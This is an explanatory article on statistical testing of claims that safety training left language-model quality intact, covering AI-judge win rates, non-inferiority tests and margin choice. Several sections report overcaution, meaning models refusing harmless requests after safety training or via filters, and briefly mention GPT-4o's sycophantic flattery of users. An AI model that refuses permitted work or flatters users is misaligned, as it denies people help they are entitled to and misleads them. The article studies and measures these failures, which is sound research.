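# When an AI judge sees no difference: testing claims that safety training did not reduce quality

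## Why "the judge saw no difference" does not show that quality held

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to act as an assistant. Safety training is the part of this second step that teaches the model not to give harmful answers, and it often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to risky requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards those that follow the developer's safety policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

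Safety training can make a model worse at its ordinary work. The most obvious problem is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that has learned to refuse questions about viruses will also refuse virology students. Performance can also fall on tasks that have nothing to do with risky topics. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 safety examples. When each example was a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. With examples that reasoned at length, it fell to 56.3%. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only about one point on a set of PhD-level science questions after training on the longer examples, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the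 model and the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, argues from the wider evidence for measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

### How the comparison works

Developers often do this measuring with a model-graded comparison. They keep a copy of the model from before the safety training (the baseline model) and set it beside the same model after the training (the safety-trained model). Both answer the same prompts. For each prompt a further language model, the judge, receives the prompt and the two answers, with nothing to mark which model wrote which, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The developer counts wins, losses and ties from the safety-trained model's side and turns them into a win rate:

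win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of prompts

A win rate of 50% means parity. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a paper on steering models away from harmful output, uses this formula with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but compares each answer with a fixed reference answer rather than one from an earlier version of the same model. In *DataShield* (2026), GPT-4o compares a fine-tuned model's answer with its predecessor's and chooses between them on instruction following, factual coverage, relevance and completeness.

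For a long time, people did the judging. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who gave AI judging its usual name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". They had GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, compare answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes on the first part, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a paper otherwise critical of AI judging, acknowledges that it generally costs less than human labour.

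An AI judge that is cheap and agrees with people can still be inaccurate on a particular question. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that developers adopted judges faster than anyone tested them. Many studies support judges by showing that their scores track human scores, but those human scores often rest on vague instructions and shifting definitions of quality.

### What 200 prompts can tell a developer

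In a hypothetical test of 200 prompts, the safety-trained model wins 90 comparisons, loses 94 and ties 16. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (90 + 8) ÷ 200, or 49%. This looks like parity, and a standard significance test would not find a significant difference.

The test assumes, as its null hypothesis, that the true win rate across all the prompts the developer might have drawn is exactly 50%. Even then, a sample of 200 would rarely give exactly 50%, because chance decides which prompts are in it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed, in either direction. Here it is about 0.8, which means that two equally good models would produce a gap of one point or more in roughly four comparisons out of five. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. This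 comparison found no statistically significant difference, so it is called a null result.

The calculation that produced the 0.8 assumed that quality was equal, so the 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that quality held.

A confidence interval is more informative. If each win scores 1, each tie a half and each loss 0, the 200 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.48. Dividing that by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, the typical size of the sampling error in the win rate. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 49%, from about 42% to 56%. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate. The interval covers the true win rates that are reasonably compatible with these data.

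Fifty per cent is among them, which is why the test came out null. So is 42%. If the share of ties stayed at 8%, the two ends of the interval would look like this to users:

| True win rate | Wins per 100 prompts | Losses per 100 prompts | Ties per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 38 | 54 | 8 |
| 50% | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| 56% | 52 | 40 | 8 |

The same 200 verdicts are compatible with a model that has become noticeably worse, losing 54 times for every 38 wins. They are also compatible with the improved model in the bottom row, and with everything in between. Even a somewhat worse score would not have been statistically significant. With 16 ties, the safety-trained model would have had to lose by 106 to 78 before p fell below 0.05.

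The judge also did see a difference on 184 of the 200 prompts. Only the totals were nearly equal, and nearly equal totals can hide many differences on individual prompts. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied a similar case, models compressed to make them cheaper to run. In 145 pairings of a model with a task, the compressed version had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of them it got different questions right. A safety-trained model could likewise do better on small talk and worse on chemistry homework while still scoring 49% overall.

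### Absence of evidence

The mistake is an old one in medicine, and the classic short statement of it is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995). Doctors called a trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between two treatments, and readers took that to mean the trial had shown there was none. Altman and Bland pointed out that the trial had usually only failed to find evidence of a difference.

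Their main example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they cared about existed, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. A test at the usual threshold comes out significant about 5% of the time even when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two situations. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

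Small trials of this sort were common. Altman and Bland cited a review of 71 "negative" trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, only 30% of which had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness. They also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the pooled results of all 24 showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. The run of null results had delayed recognition of a treatment that worked. Altman and Bland advised using a confidence interval to see how large the effect might be before looking at the p-value.

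Thirty years later, Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, still had to remind biologists that a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. The reminder matters even more for safety training. A drug company normally hopes for a significant difference, so a small trial hurts its chances, whereas a developer who wants to report that quality held hopes for a null result, and the easiest way to get one is to run a small or insensitive comparison.

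### Four ways to miss a real loss

A comparison can return a null result although the safety-trained model is worse, and there are four main ways for this to happen.

1. There were too few prompts. If the true win rate were 45%, a comparison like the invented one would reach significance only about one time in three. How many prompts are enough depends on how small a loss the developer needs to catch.

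2. The judge cannot see the loss. A judge that cannot tell a sound proof from a plausible wrong one will split its verdicts on proofs more or less evenly, whichever model wrote the better ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other and only about 70% when the two were close, and two versions of the same model will often be close.

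3. A bias in the judge offsets the loss. Suppose safety training makes answers longer and less accurate, and the judge favours length: the two effects can cancel. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of their own lists, two of the three judges they tried in 2023 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, though GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time.

4. The loss fell on something the comparison never examined. Over-refusal shows itself on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a set of everyday prompts may contain none. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, make this point about standard tests of usefulness, which rarely set off a model's safety mechanisms.

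Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between random error, which makes repeated measurements scatter, and systematic error, which pushes them all in the same direction. Testing more prompts reduces the scatter, but it does not correct for a judge's preference for long answers or for a missing kind of prompt. It may also mislead the developer further by producing a narrow, convincing interval around the wrong number.

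Yoon and colleagues took four open models and made a counterpart of each by removing the internal direction associated with refusal. They then had GPT-5-mini compare the two versions' answers to harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in English and five other languages. The judge generally preferred the version without the safeguards more often in the other languages than in English, so an English-only comparison would have understated the loss of quality for people using those languages. Counting refusals would also have missed much of the loss, because on two of the three prompt sets the versions differed little in how often they refused, and much of the loss was in answers that complied but gave less usable detail.

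Two companies have published accounts of quality losses that their checks missed and that reached users. Neither loss involved safety training, but the same reasoning failed. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line limiting the length of replies to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It had tested the change for several weeks and found "no regressions in the set of evaluations we ran" (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

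The other case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the pre-launch evaluations and a small user trial generally looked good, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results. It shipped the update and then had to withdraw it.

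A null result may still be correct. Safety training sometimes reduces quality very little, as the one-point loss in DeepSeek's model suggests, and a change in method can even improve it. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse risky requests and one to give as much help as the safety policy allowed, and the second was more helpful when its answers were safe. That experiment compared two kinds of safety training, so it doesn't show how much either reduced quality compared with no safety training. A developer who sees 49% on 200 prompts may well have a model that is as good as before, or better. To find out, the developer first has to decide how large a loss would matter.

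## Decide how much loss would matter, and test for that

A sample of prompts can rule out a loss of a stated size, but it cannot show that the loss is exactly zero, because a small enough loss would always go undetected. So before running the comparison, the developer picks a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and afterwards tests whether the results exclude a loss that large. Singh calls this certification, as distinct from detecting a difference.

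Suppose the developer repeats the hypothetical 200-prompt test with 1,000 prompts, this time deciding beforehand that a 5-point fall in the win rate, from 50% to 45%, would be too much. The safety-trained model wins 460 comparisons, loses 480 and ties 60. Its win rate is (460 + 30) ÷ 1,000, or 49%, the same as before, but the standard error is about 1.53 percentage points instead of 3.4. In the ordinary test, the difference from 50% is again not statistically significant, with p at about 0.5.

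### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the safety-trained model is unacceptably worse. If w is the true win rate and m is the margin:

- null hypothesis: w ≤ 50% − m
- alternative hypothesis: w > 50% − m

A small or noisy comparison therefore works against the developer here, instead of producing a convenient null result. To pass, the observed win rate has to be far enough above the line at 50% − m:

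z = (observed win rate − (50% − m)) ÷ standard error

The developer rejects the null hypothesis if z is above 1.645. That would happen by chance 5% of the time if the true win rate were exactly on the line, and less often if it were below the line. With a 5-point margin, the line is at 45%, z is (49 − 45) ÷ 1.53, or 2.6, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.005, so the model passes. With a 3-point margin, the line is at 47%, z is 1.3 and p is about 0.10, so the model fails.

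A confidence interval leads to the same results. The 90% interval matches the one-sided test because it leaves 5% in each tail. It is 49% plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 46.5% to 51.5%. The model passes if the lower end is above the line, so it passes the 5-point test (45%) and fails the 3-point test (47%). Most of the interval is above 47%, so failing the 3-point test means only that the developer has too few prompts to rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

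Drug regulators usually want stronger evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) both use the 95% interval, which amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%. With that interval, the lower end in the example drops to 46.0%, and both verdicts stay the same. In a closer case the choice of interval could change the verdict, so the developer should state which one it used.

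### The equivalence test

An equivalence test adds an upper limit. The usual version is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, or TOST, which Schuirmann described in 1987 for checking that two drug products deliver similar amounts of a drug to the body. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains it for psychologists. It has two null hypotheses, and the developer has to reject both:

- the model is too much worse: w ≤ 50% − m
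- the model is too much better: w ≥ 50% + m

The z for the lower limit is the one above. For the upper limit it is:

z = (observed win rate − (50% + m)) ÷ standard error

and it has to be below −1.645. With a 5-point margin the upper limit is 55%, so z is (49 − 55) ÷ 1.53, or −3.9. Both tests reject, and the two models are equivalent within 5 points. The p-value to report is the larger of the two, here 0.005. In interval form, the whole 90% interval has to lie between 45% and 55%.

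Running two tests at 5% still keeps the risk of a false verdict at or below 5%. The true win rate cannot be both below 45% and above 55%, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and only that one can be wrongly rejected.

### Which of the two a "no degradation" claim needs

A developer who reports no degradation is claiming that the model did not get worse, which is still true if it got better. That claim calls for a non-inferiority test rather than an equivalence test. The FDA makes the same distinction for drugs, treating a new drug that beats the old one as non-inferior but not equivalent. If the safety-trained model had won 58% of the 1,000 comparisons, it would easily pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. It would fail because it had improved, which is not a good reason to withhold it.

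In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) also used a non-inferiority test, to decide when a language model can replace one of the people who label a dataset. They measured how well the labellers agreed with one another before and after the substitution, and chose non-inferiority because an equivalence test would reject a model that raised agreement. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority testing for comparing a candidate prediction model with an existing one on the same data, especially when the candidate has an advantage that the accuracy score does not capture, such as lower cost. A safety-trained model fits that description, since a comparison of ordinary helpfulness does not capture the benefit of its training.

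In an example from Lakens, an early experiment had found that people who saw organic food judged others more harshly. A later study with 184 participants found almost no difference, with averages of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, and TOST excluded differences larger than 0.384 in either direction. Lakens notes that one test against the upper limit would have been enough, because the original claim was only that organic food made people harsher.

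An equivalence test is appropriate when a change in either direction would cause trouble. A generic drug that puts too much of the active ingredient into the blood may be as unwelcome as one that puts in too little. Regulators therefore want the 90% interval for the ratio of the two products to fall between 0.80 and 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*). A developer who tells researchers that they can switch from the baseline model to the safety-trained model halfway through an experiment is also making a two-sided claim, because an unexplained improvement would spoil their data too.

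### Four possible results

Lakens lists four possible results of running an ordinary test alongside an equivalence test: equivalent and not different, different and not equivalent, both different and equivalent, and undetermined. The table applies these to win rates with a 5-point margin. The first row has 420 wins, 520 losses and 60 ties, and the third has the same proportions as the 1,000-prompt example.

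| Prompts | Win rate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 42.5% to 47.5% | 42.0% to 48.0% | Different |
| 1,000 | 49% | 46.5% to 51.5% | 46.0% to 52.0% | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 49% | 48.2% to 49.8% | 48.1% to 49.9% | Both: a real but negligible difference |
| 200 | 49% | 43.4% to 54.6% | 42.4% to 55.6% | Inconclusive |

The same 49% supports different conclusions depending on the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval includes 50% and the 90% interval reaches below 45%, so the developer cannot conclude either that the models differ or that they are equivalent. With 1,000 prompts, the developer can rule out a loss of 5 points. With 10,000, the developer can be fairly sure that the model is slightly worse, and even more confident that the loss is well under 5 points. An ordinary test for a difference, used alone, would give null results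 for both the 200-prompt and 1,000-prompt comparisons, and would make the most precise comparison look like the worst result.

A "different" result does not by itself show that the loss is larger than the margin. In the first row, the model is significantly worse than the baseline, but the interval runs from well below 45% to well above it, so the loss could be smaller or larger than the margin. The developer could conclude that it is larger only if the whole interval were below 45%.

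When a difference is both statistically significant and within the equivalence margin, the result is only as reassuring as the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each model's accuracy in the two languages differed by less than 10 points. All 12 models that scored high enough to test were equivalent by this standard. For four of them, a more sensitive test on puzzles matched across the two languages also found a significant difference, of up to 4.8 points. *NOLLI* describes these gaps as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". That description is fair for comparing the difficulty of puzzles, because the 10-point margin matches the tolerance that the benchmark allows in setting its difficulty levels. A company whose model lost 4.8 points of accuracy after safety training would need a different argument for calling the loss negligible.

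### What a margin on the win rate means

Five points sounds small. To see what it allows, suppose safety training ruins a share r of the answers, so that the safety-trained model loses all of those comparisons, and leaves the other answers exactly as good as before. On the unchanged prompts the model still scores 50% on average, and on the ruined ones it scores nothing:

w = (1 − r) × 50% + r × 0% = 50% − r/2

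The win rate falls by only half the share of ruined answers, because the model was expected to win only half of those comparisons. A 5-point margin therefore allows one ruined answer in ten, a 3-point margin about one in 17, and a 1-point margin one in 50. In the 1,000-prompt example, the lower end of the 90% interval is 46.5%, which corresponds to 7% of answers ruined, so the developer can rule out 10% but not 7%.

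All this assumes that the judge always spots a ruined answer. If the judge makes mistakes, the measured fall is smaller, so the same margin allows more damage.

Different losses can produce the same 45% win rate, because the win rate combines gains and losses into one number. The model might have become slightly worse on half the prompts, winning 40% of those comparisons instead of 50%. Or it might have ruined 15% of its answers and clearly improved another 5%. Users would probably mind the ruined answers far more than the slightly worse ones, so it helps to set a separate limit on the share of ruined answers, such as refusals of harmless requests that the baseline model answered.

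That limit needs its own number, since a margin that looks strict on one scale can be loose on another. If the baseline model refuses 2% of harmless requests, a 5-point margin would allow the safety-trained model to refuse 7%, more than three times as many. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, found the same problem in the margins of 174 medical trials. Among trials that counted successes and failures, the median margin allowed a success rate 10 points lower than the standard treatment's. The standard treatments succeeded in 82% of patients on average, so a 10-point drop would increase failures by roughly half, from 18% to 28% of patients.

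### How to justify the number

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. A new drug that lost that much might not work at all. M2 is the largest medically acceptable loss, and it cannot be larger than M1.

The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug for dissolving clots after a heart attack, which the manufacturer compared with the older streptokinase. Pooled placebo trials showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1. The FDA used 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

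Trials of heart drugs now usually require a new drug to keep at least half of the old drug's benefit. In antibiotic trials, where the drugs work much better than a placebo, margins of 10 to 15 percentage points are common. Neither figure suits a test of whether safety training preserved quality, because that test must show that the model is nearly as good as before. The FDA explains that these drug trials mostly aim to show that a new drug works, and that passing one rarely shows it is as good as the old drug.

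The reasoning behind M1 can still set an upper limit on the margin. A language model has no placebo, but its previous release can usually serve as the comparison. If the baseline model had a win rate of 60% against the previous release, and the lower end of the interval was 58%, the upgrade gained at least 8 points over an even 50%. A safety-trained model that lost all 8 points would be roughly as good as the previous release, so the margin should be well below 8 points.

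Halving the benefit doesn't establish whether losing 4 points would be acceptable. The European Medicines Agency rejects a fraction of the old drug's benefit as a medical justification unless someone has considered what losing that much would mean for patients. A large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable. The same objection applies to margins that look small only next to some bigger gap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allowed a 5-point margin when testing whether eight models in the same performance group were equivalent, because another group of models was 30 to 48 points away. That reason is sensible for a reader choosing between the groups, but someone who already uses one of the eight models still wouldn't know whether losing 5 points matters.

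The agency recommends starting from outcomes that patients care about, consulting experts and patients, and looking at differences judged unimportant in earlier trials. A developer can similarly express the margin as a number of ruined answers, ask the people who would receive them whether that many would matter, and check how large a fall in quality led to complaints after past updates. Anthropic reversed its limit on reply length after a 3% drop on one evaluation, which suggests that a company may find losses of a few per cent worth undoing, although that figure was not a win rate.

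Tomek and colleagues describe a way to derive a margin from a known consequence. Suppose a drug halves the force of a muscle, and a rise in acidity of about 0.3 pH units is known to do the same. To test whether acidity is the cause, a researcher could set the margin at 0.1 pH units, well below the change that would explain the weakness. Omar and colleagues based their margin on how much people disagree, allowing the model to increase that disagreement by at most 10%. Their margin is therefore tight where people nearly always agree and looser where they often differ. That flexibility is harder to defend when comparing answer quality, because people may disagree about which of two essays is better and still all notice if the model stops writing essays.

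Lakens and the European Medicines Agency disagree about whether the available sample size should determine the margin. Lakens suggests that when psychologists have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, they can use the smallest effect their sample would reliably detect. The agency considers it bad practice to adopt an "arbitrary achievable margin" because a trial large enough for a proper one is not feasible, and says the company should admit that it cannot show what it wanted to. Lakens's advice helps researchers describe how large an effect a limited study can rule out. The agency's rule is better for safety training because a developer is making a promise to users, and extra prompts cost it much less than extra patients cost a hospital.

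The other disagreement is about whether a benefit elsewhere can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin when the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European agency doesn't allow one for an advantage the company only expects, but it accepts that an advantage demonstrated in the trial can make up for some lost effectiveness in the final weighing of benefits and risks. Safety training is meant to provide this kind of advantage, so developers may be tempted to widen the quality margin because the model will be safer. Keeping quality and safety separate is more informative, because a developer can then report that safety training may have lowered the win rate by up to 3.5 points, report how much it reduced harmful answers, and argue that the exchange was worthwhile.

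### Why the margin has to come first

In the 1,000-prompt example, a developer who sees the interval before choosing a margin knows that 4 points will pass and 3 will not, and can easily find good reasons for choosing 4. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial, because the company would struggle to prove that the results did not influence its choice. The agency is also wary of companies that fail to show that a drug is better and then claim from the same trial that it is no worse. A developer who hoped for an improvement, got 49% and then looked for a margin would be doing the same thing.

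The simplest protection is to write a dated note, before the judge sees any answers, that gives the margin, the reason for it, the choice of interval and how ties count. Lakens asks authors to state the margin prominently when they report equivalence, as do Tomek and colleagues, since "equivalent" means little without it.

A developer who failed to set a margin can still report the tightest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, chose to do this. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant, and any margin would have rested on the researchers' own judgment. They therefore reported the smallest margin at which both one-sided tests would reject. In the 1,000-prompt example, that margin is 3.5 points, the distance from 50% down to 46.5%. Reporting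 it accurately describes what the comparison ruled out and leaves readers to decide whether a loss of 3.5 points would matter. It becomes misleading only if the developer presents 3.5 points as the standard the model had to meet.

### Small losses that add up

A model can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse. Gladstone and Vach estimated how often this happens in medicine. For each of their 174 trials, they simulated 10,000 similar ones, drawing the true effects from a distribution in which 69% of new treatments were worse than the old. For the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were really worse. This figure depends heavily on the starting assumption. When only half of the new treatments were worse, the average share was 36%. Developers often expect safety training to reduce quality somewhat, so the 69% assumption may be closer to their situation.

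One small loss may be acceptable by definition, but developers update their models repeatedly. Suppose each of five rounds of safety training ruins the answers to a further 6% of prompts, and the developer compares each version with the one just before it:

| Round | Answers ruined so far | Win rate against the previous version | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
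| 2 | 12% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 | 18% | 47% | 41% |
| 4 | 24% | 47% | 38% |
| 5 | 30% | 47% | 35% |

With 10,000 prompts in each comparison, every round would almost certainly pass a test against its predecessor with a 5-point margin. Answers that earlier rounds ruined don't count against the new version, because they are equally bad in both versions. After five rounds judged "no worse", nearly a third of the answers would be useless. A comparison with the original model would have failed in the second round.

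Medical statisticians call this biocreep. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated sequences of 11 trials, one against a placebo and then ten in which each new drug had to keep half the benefit of an existing one. If a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, biocreep was rare, and at most 6% of sequences led to approval of an ineffective drug. It was more common when the share of patients who could benefit shrank over time. In one version of that scenario, no sequence led to approval of an ineffective drug when new drugs were drawn from a fixed range of quality, but 23% did when new drugs were, on average, slightly worse than the current standard. Repeated safety training could resemble this last case if each round tends to leave the model slightly worse than the previous round did.

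In medicine, the remedy is to keep the point of comparison fixed. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends testing successive antibiotics against the same high-quality drug. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine treatments, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the idea to medical software that keeps learning after approval. One simple policy it considers compares every update with the first approved version, and another compares each update with the current version. Neither controls the errors that build up over many tests. If a developer tested ten updates that were each exactly 5 points worse than the comparison model, the chance that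 at least one would pass a 5-point test would be about 40%. In the paper's simulations, biocreep occurred regularly under policies without such control. Policies that controlled errors over the whole sequence limited biocreep and still approved most of the useful updates.

Comparing against a fixed early model is therefore necessary but not enough. It stops the total loss from growing unnoticed, but a model that had climbed to 60% against the original could fall back to 50% and still pass. Comparing each version with its predecessor too would catch a sudden fall of that kind. To guard against a slow one, a developer can replace the fixed model whenever a later version is clearly better, but should not replace it with a worse one.

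The early model also has to answer new prompts, because what people ask a chatbot changes from year to year. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods for controlling errors over a sequence work only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. The developer should keep the original model working and run it again beside each new version, on prompts that reflect what users currently ask.

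## Choose prompts and measures that could reveal the loss

A margin covers only the prompts in the comparison. If safety training worsens the answers to one kind of prompt, and the comparison contains hardly any prompts of that kind, the model can pass comfortably and still be much worse for the people who send them. The developer therefore needs some idea of what safety training tends to damage before collecting prompts.

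### Losses that researchers have measured

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reasoning. Their s1.1-32B model lost accuracy after training on 1,000 safety examples. They measured this with three tests that have known correct answers: AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level science) and MATH500 (broader mathematics problems). They also counted the model's harmful answers to 1,000 prompts.

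| Measure | Before safety training | After examples with long reasoning | After examples with short refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, correct | 40.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| GPQA, correct | 58.6% | 51.5% | 35.4% |
| MATH500, correct | 91.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer, but its average score fell to 32.5%. That is below the 40.8% scored by Qwen-32B-instruct, the model s1.1-32B was before its reasoning training. With the longer examples, the size of the loss depended on the test. The score fell by 4 points on MATH500 and by 10 on AIME24, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a 10-point drop is three problems.

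Safety training does not always cause losses this large. The creators of the longer examples had reported that training on them could raise some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues did not find this. They suspect that DeepSeek's model lost so little accuracy with those examples because a related DeepSeek model had written them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to avoid the loss, one of which freezes, during safety training, the parameters that matter most for reasoning. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), changing the wording and structure of the refusals in the training data made a negligible difference to scores on six standard benchmarks. A developer cannot assume either a large loss or none, and so has to measure reasoning directly.

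Safety training can also stop a model from using knowledge that it still has. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 questions from two opinion surveys to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions were on subjects that safety training often targets, such as LGBTQ+ acceptance and domestic violence. The open model OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of these after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. A test that scored only those answers would have shown an improvement, even though refusals nearly quadrupled.

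Zahraei and colleagues also examined the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer when they refused. Across all the models, these probabilities were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690), which suggests that training had blocked the knowledge rather than erased it. The difference is small, and the average gap disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions. Those training stages also taught the models many things besides safety. *EvalSafetyGap* finds other evidence that some later training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge, but only in selected models.

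The best evidence on over-refusal is a comparison table in Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *X-Boundary*. They trained three open models in several ways to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to act against its safety training, and tested the models before and after. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, OR-Bench and PHTest, which consist of harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body.

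| Model and training | MMLU, correct | GSM8K, correct | XSTest, refused | OR-Bench, refused | PHTest, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 68.3% | 79.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| The same, after circuit breaking | 67.7% | 78.5% | 23.6% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, after X-Boundary | 67.9% | 78.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, before | 74.3% | 80.7% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
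| The same, after gradient ascent | 74.6% | 80.4% | 58.4% | 67.7% | 85.3% |

Circuit breaking, which alters a model's internal representations of harmful material, lowered Llama's MMLU score by 0.6 points, while its refusals on OR-Bench rose from 8% to 36%. After gradient ascent, which trains a model away from harmful answers, Qwen refused two-thirds of the OR-Bench prompts, yet its MMLU score rose.

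The X-Boundary row shows why one over-refusal test may not be enough. Lu and colleagues designed this method to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. It left refusals unchanged on OR-Bench but doubled them on PHTest.

### How a large loss disappears in an average

Suppose that prompts like those in OR-Bench make up 2% of what users send. Circuit breaking raised refusals on them by 28 points, so the share of all answers ruined is:

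2% × 28% = 0.56%

Since the win rate falls by half the share of ruined answers, it drops by about 0.3 points, from 50% to 49.7%. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the test could not detect this loss, and the model would pass with any margin a developer is likely to choose. In a set made up entirely of such prompts, the same change would lower the win rate by 14 points, because 28% of the answers would be ruined.

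The overall figure is still correct, because the average user loses very little. But the loss falls on a few users, who may be nurses, virologists or security engineers whose work depends on these questions. A developer who samples prompts from real traffic and reports a single average is in effect weighting these users only by their numbers.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a real example, though its refusals came from separate filters rather than from training. When the filters stopped a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, which combines ten tests. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026)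 reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms.

Accuracy can fall just as unevenly. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added 11 defences to open models without retraining them. One was LlamaGuard, a second model that checks each answer before release. With LlamaGuard, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy stayed at 81% on GSM8K and fell by less than half a point on a harder mathematics test. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the drops from 31% to 9% on law questions and from 53% to 15% on health questions.

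### Finding prompts that a cautious model would refuse

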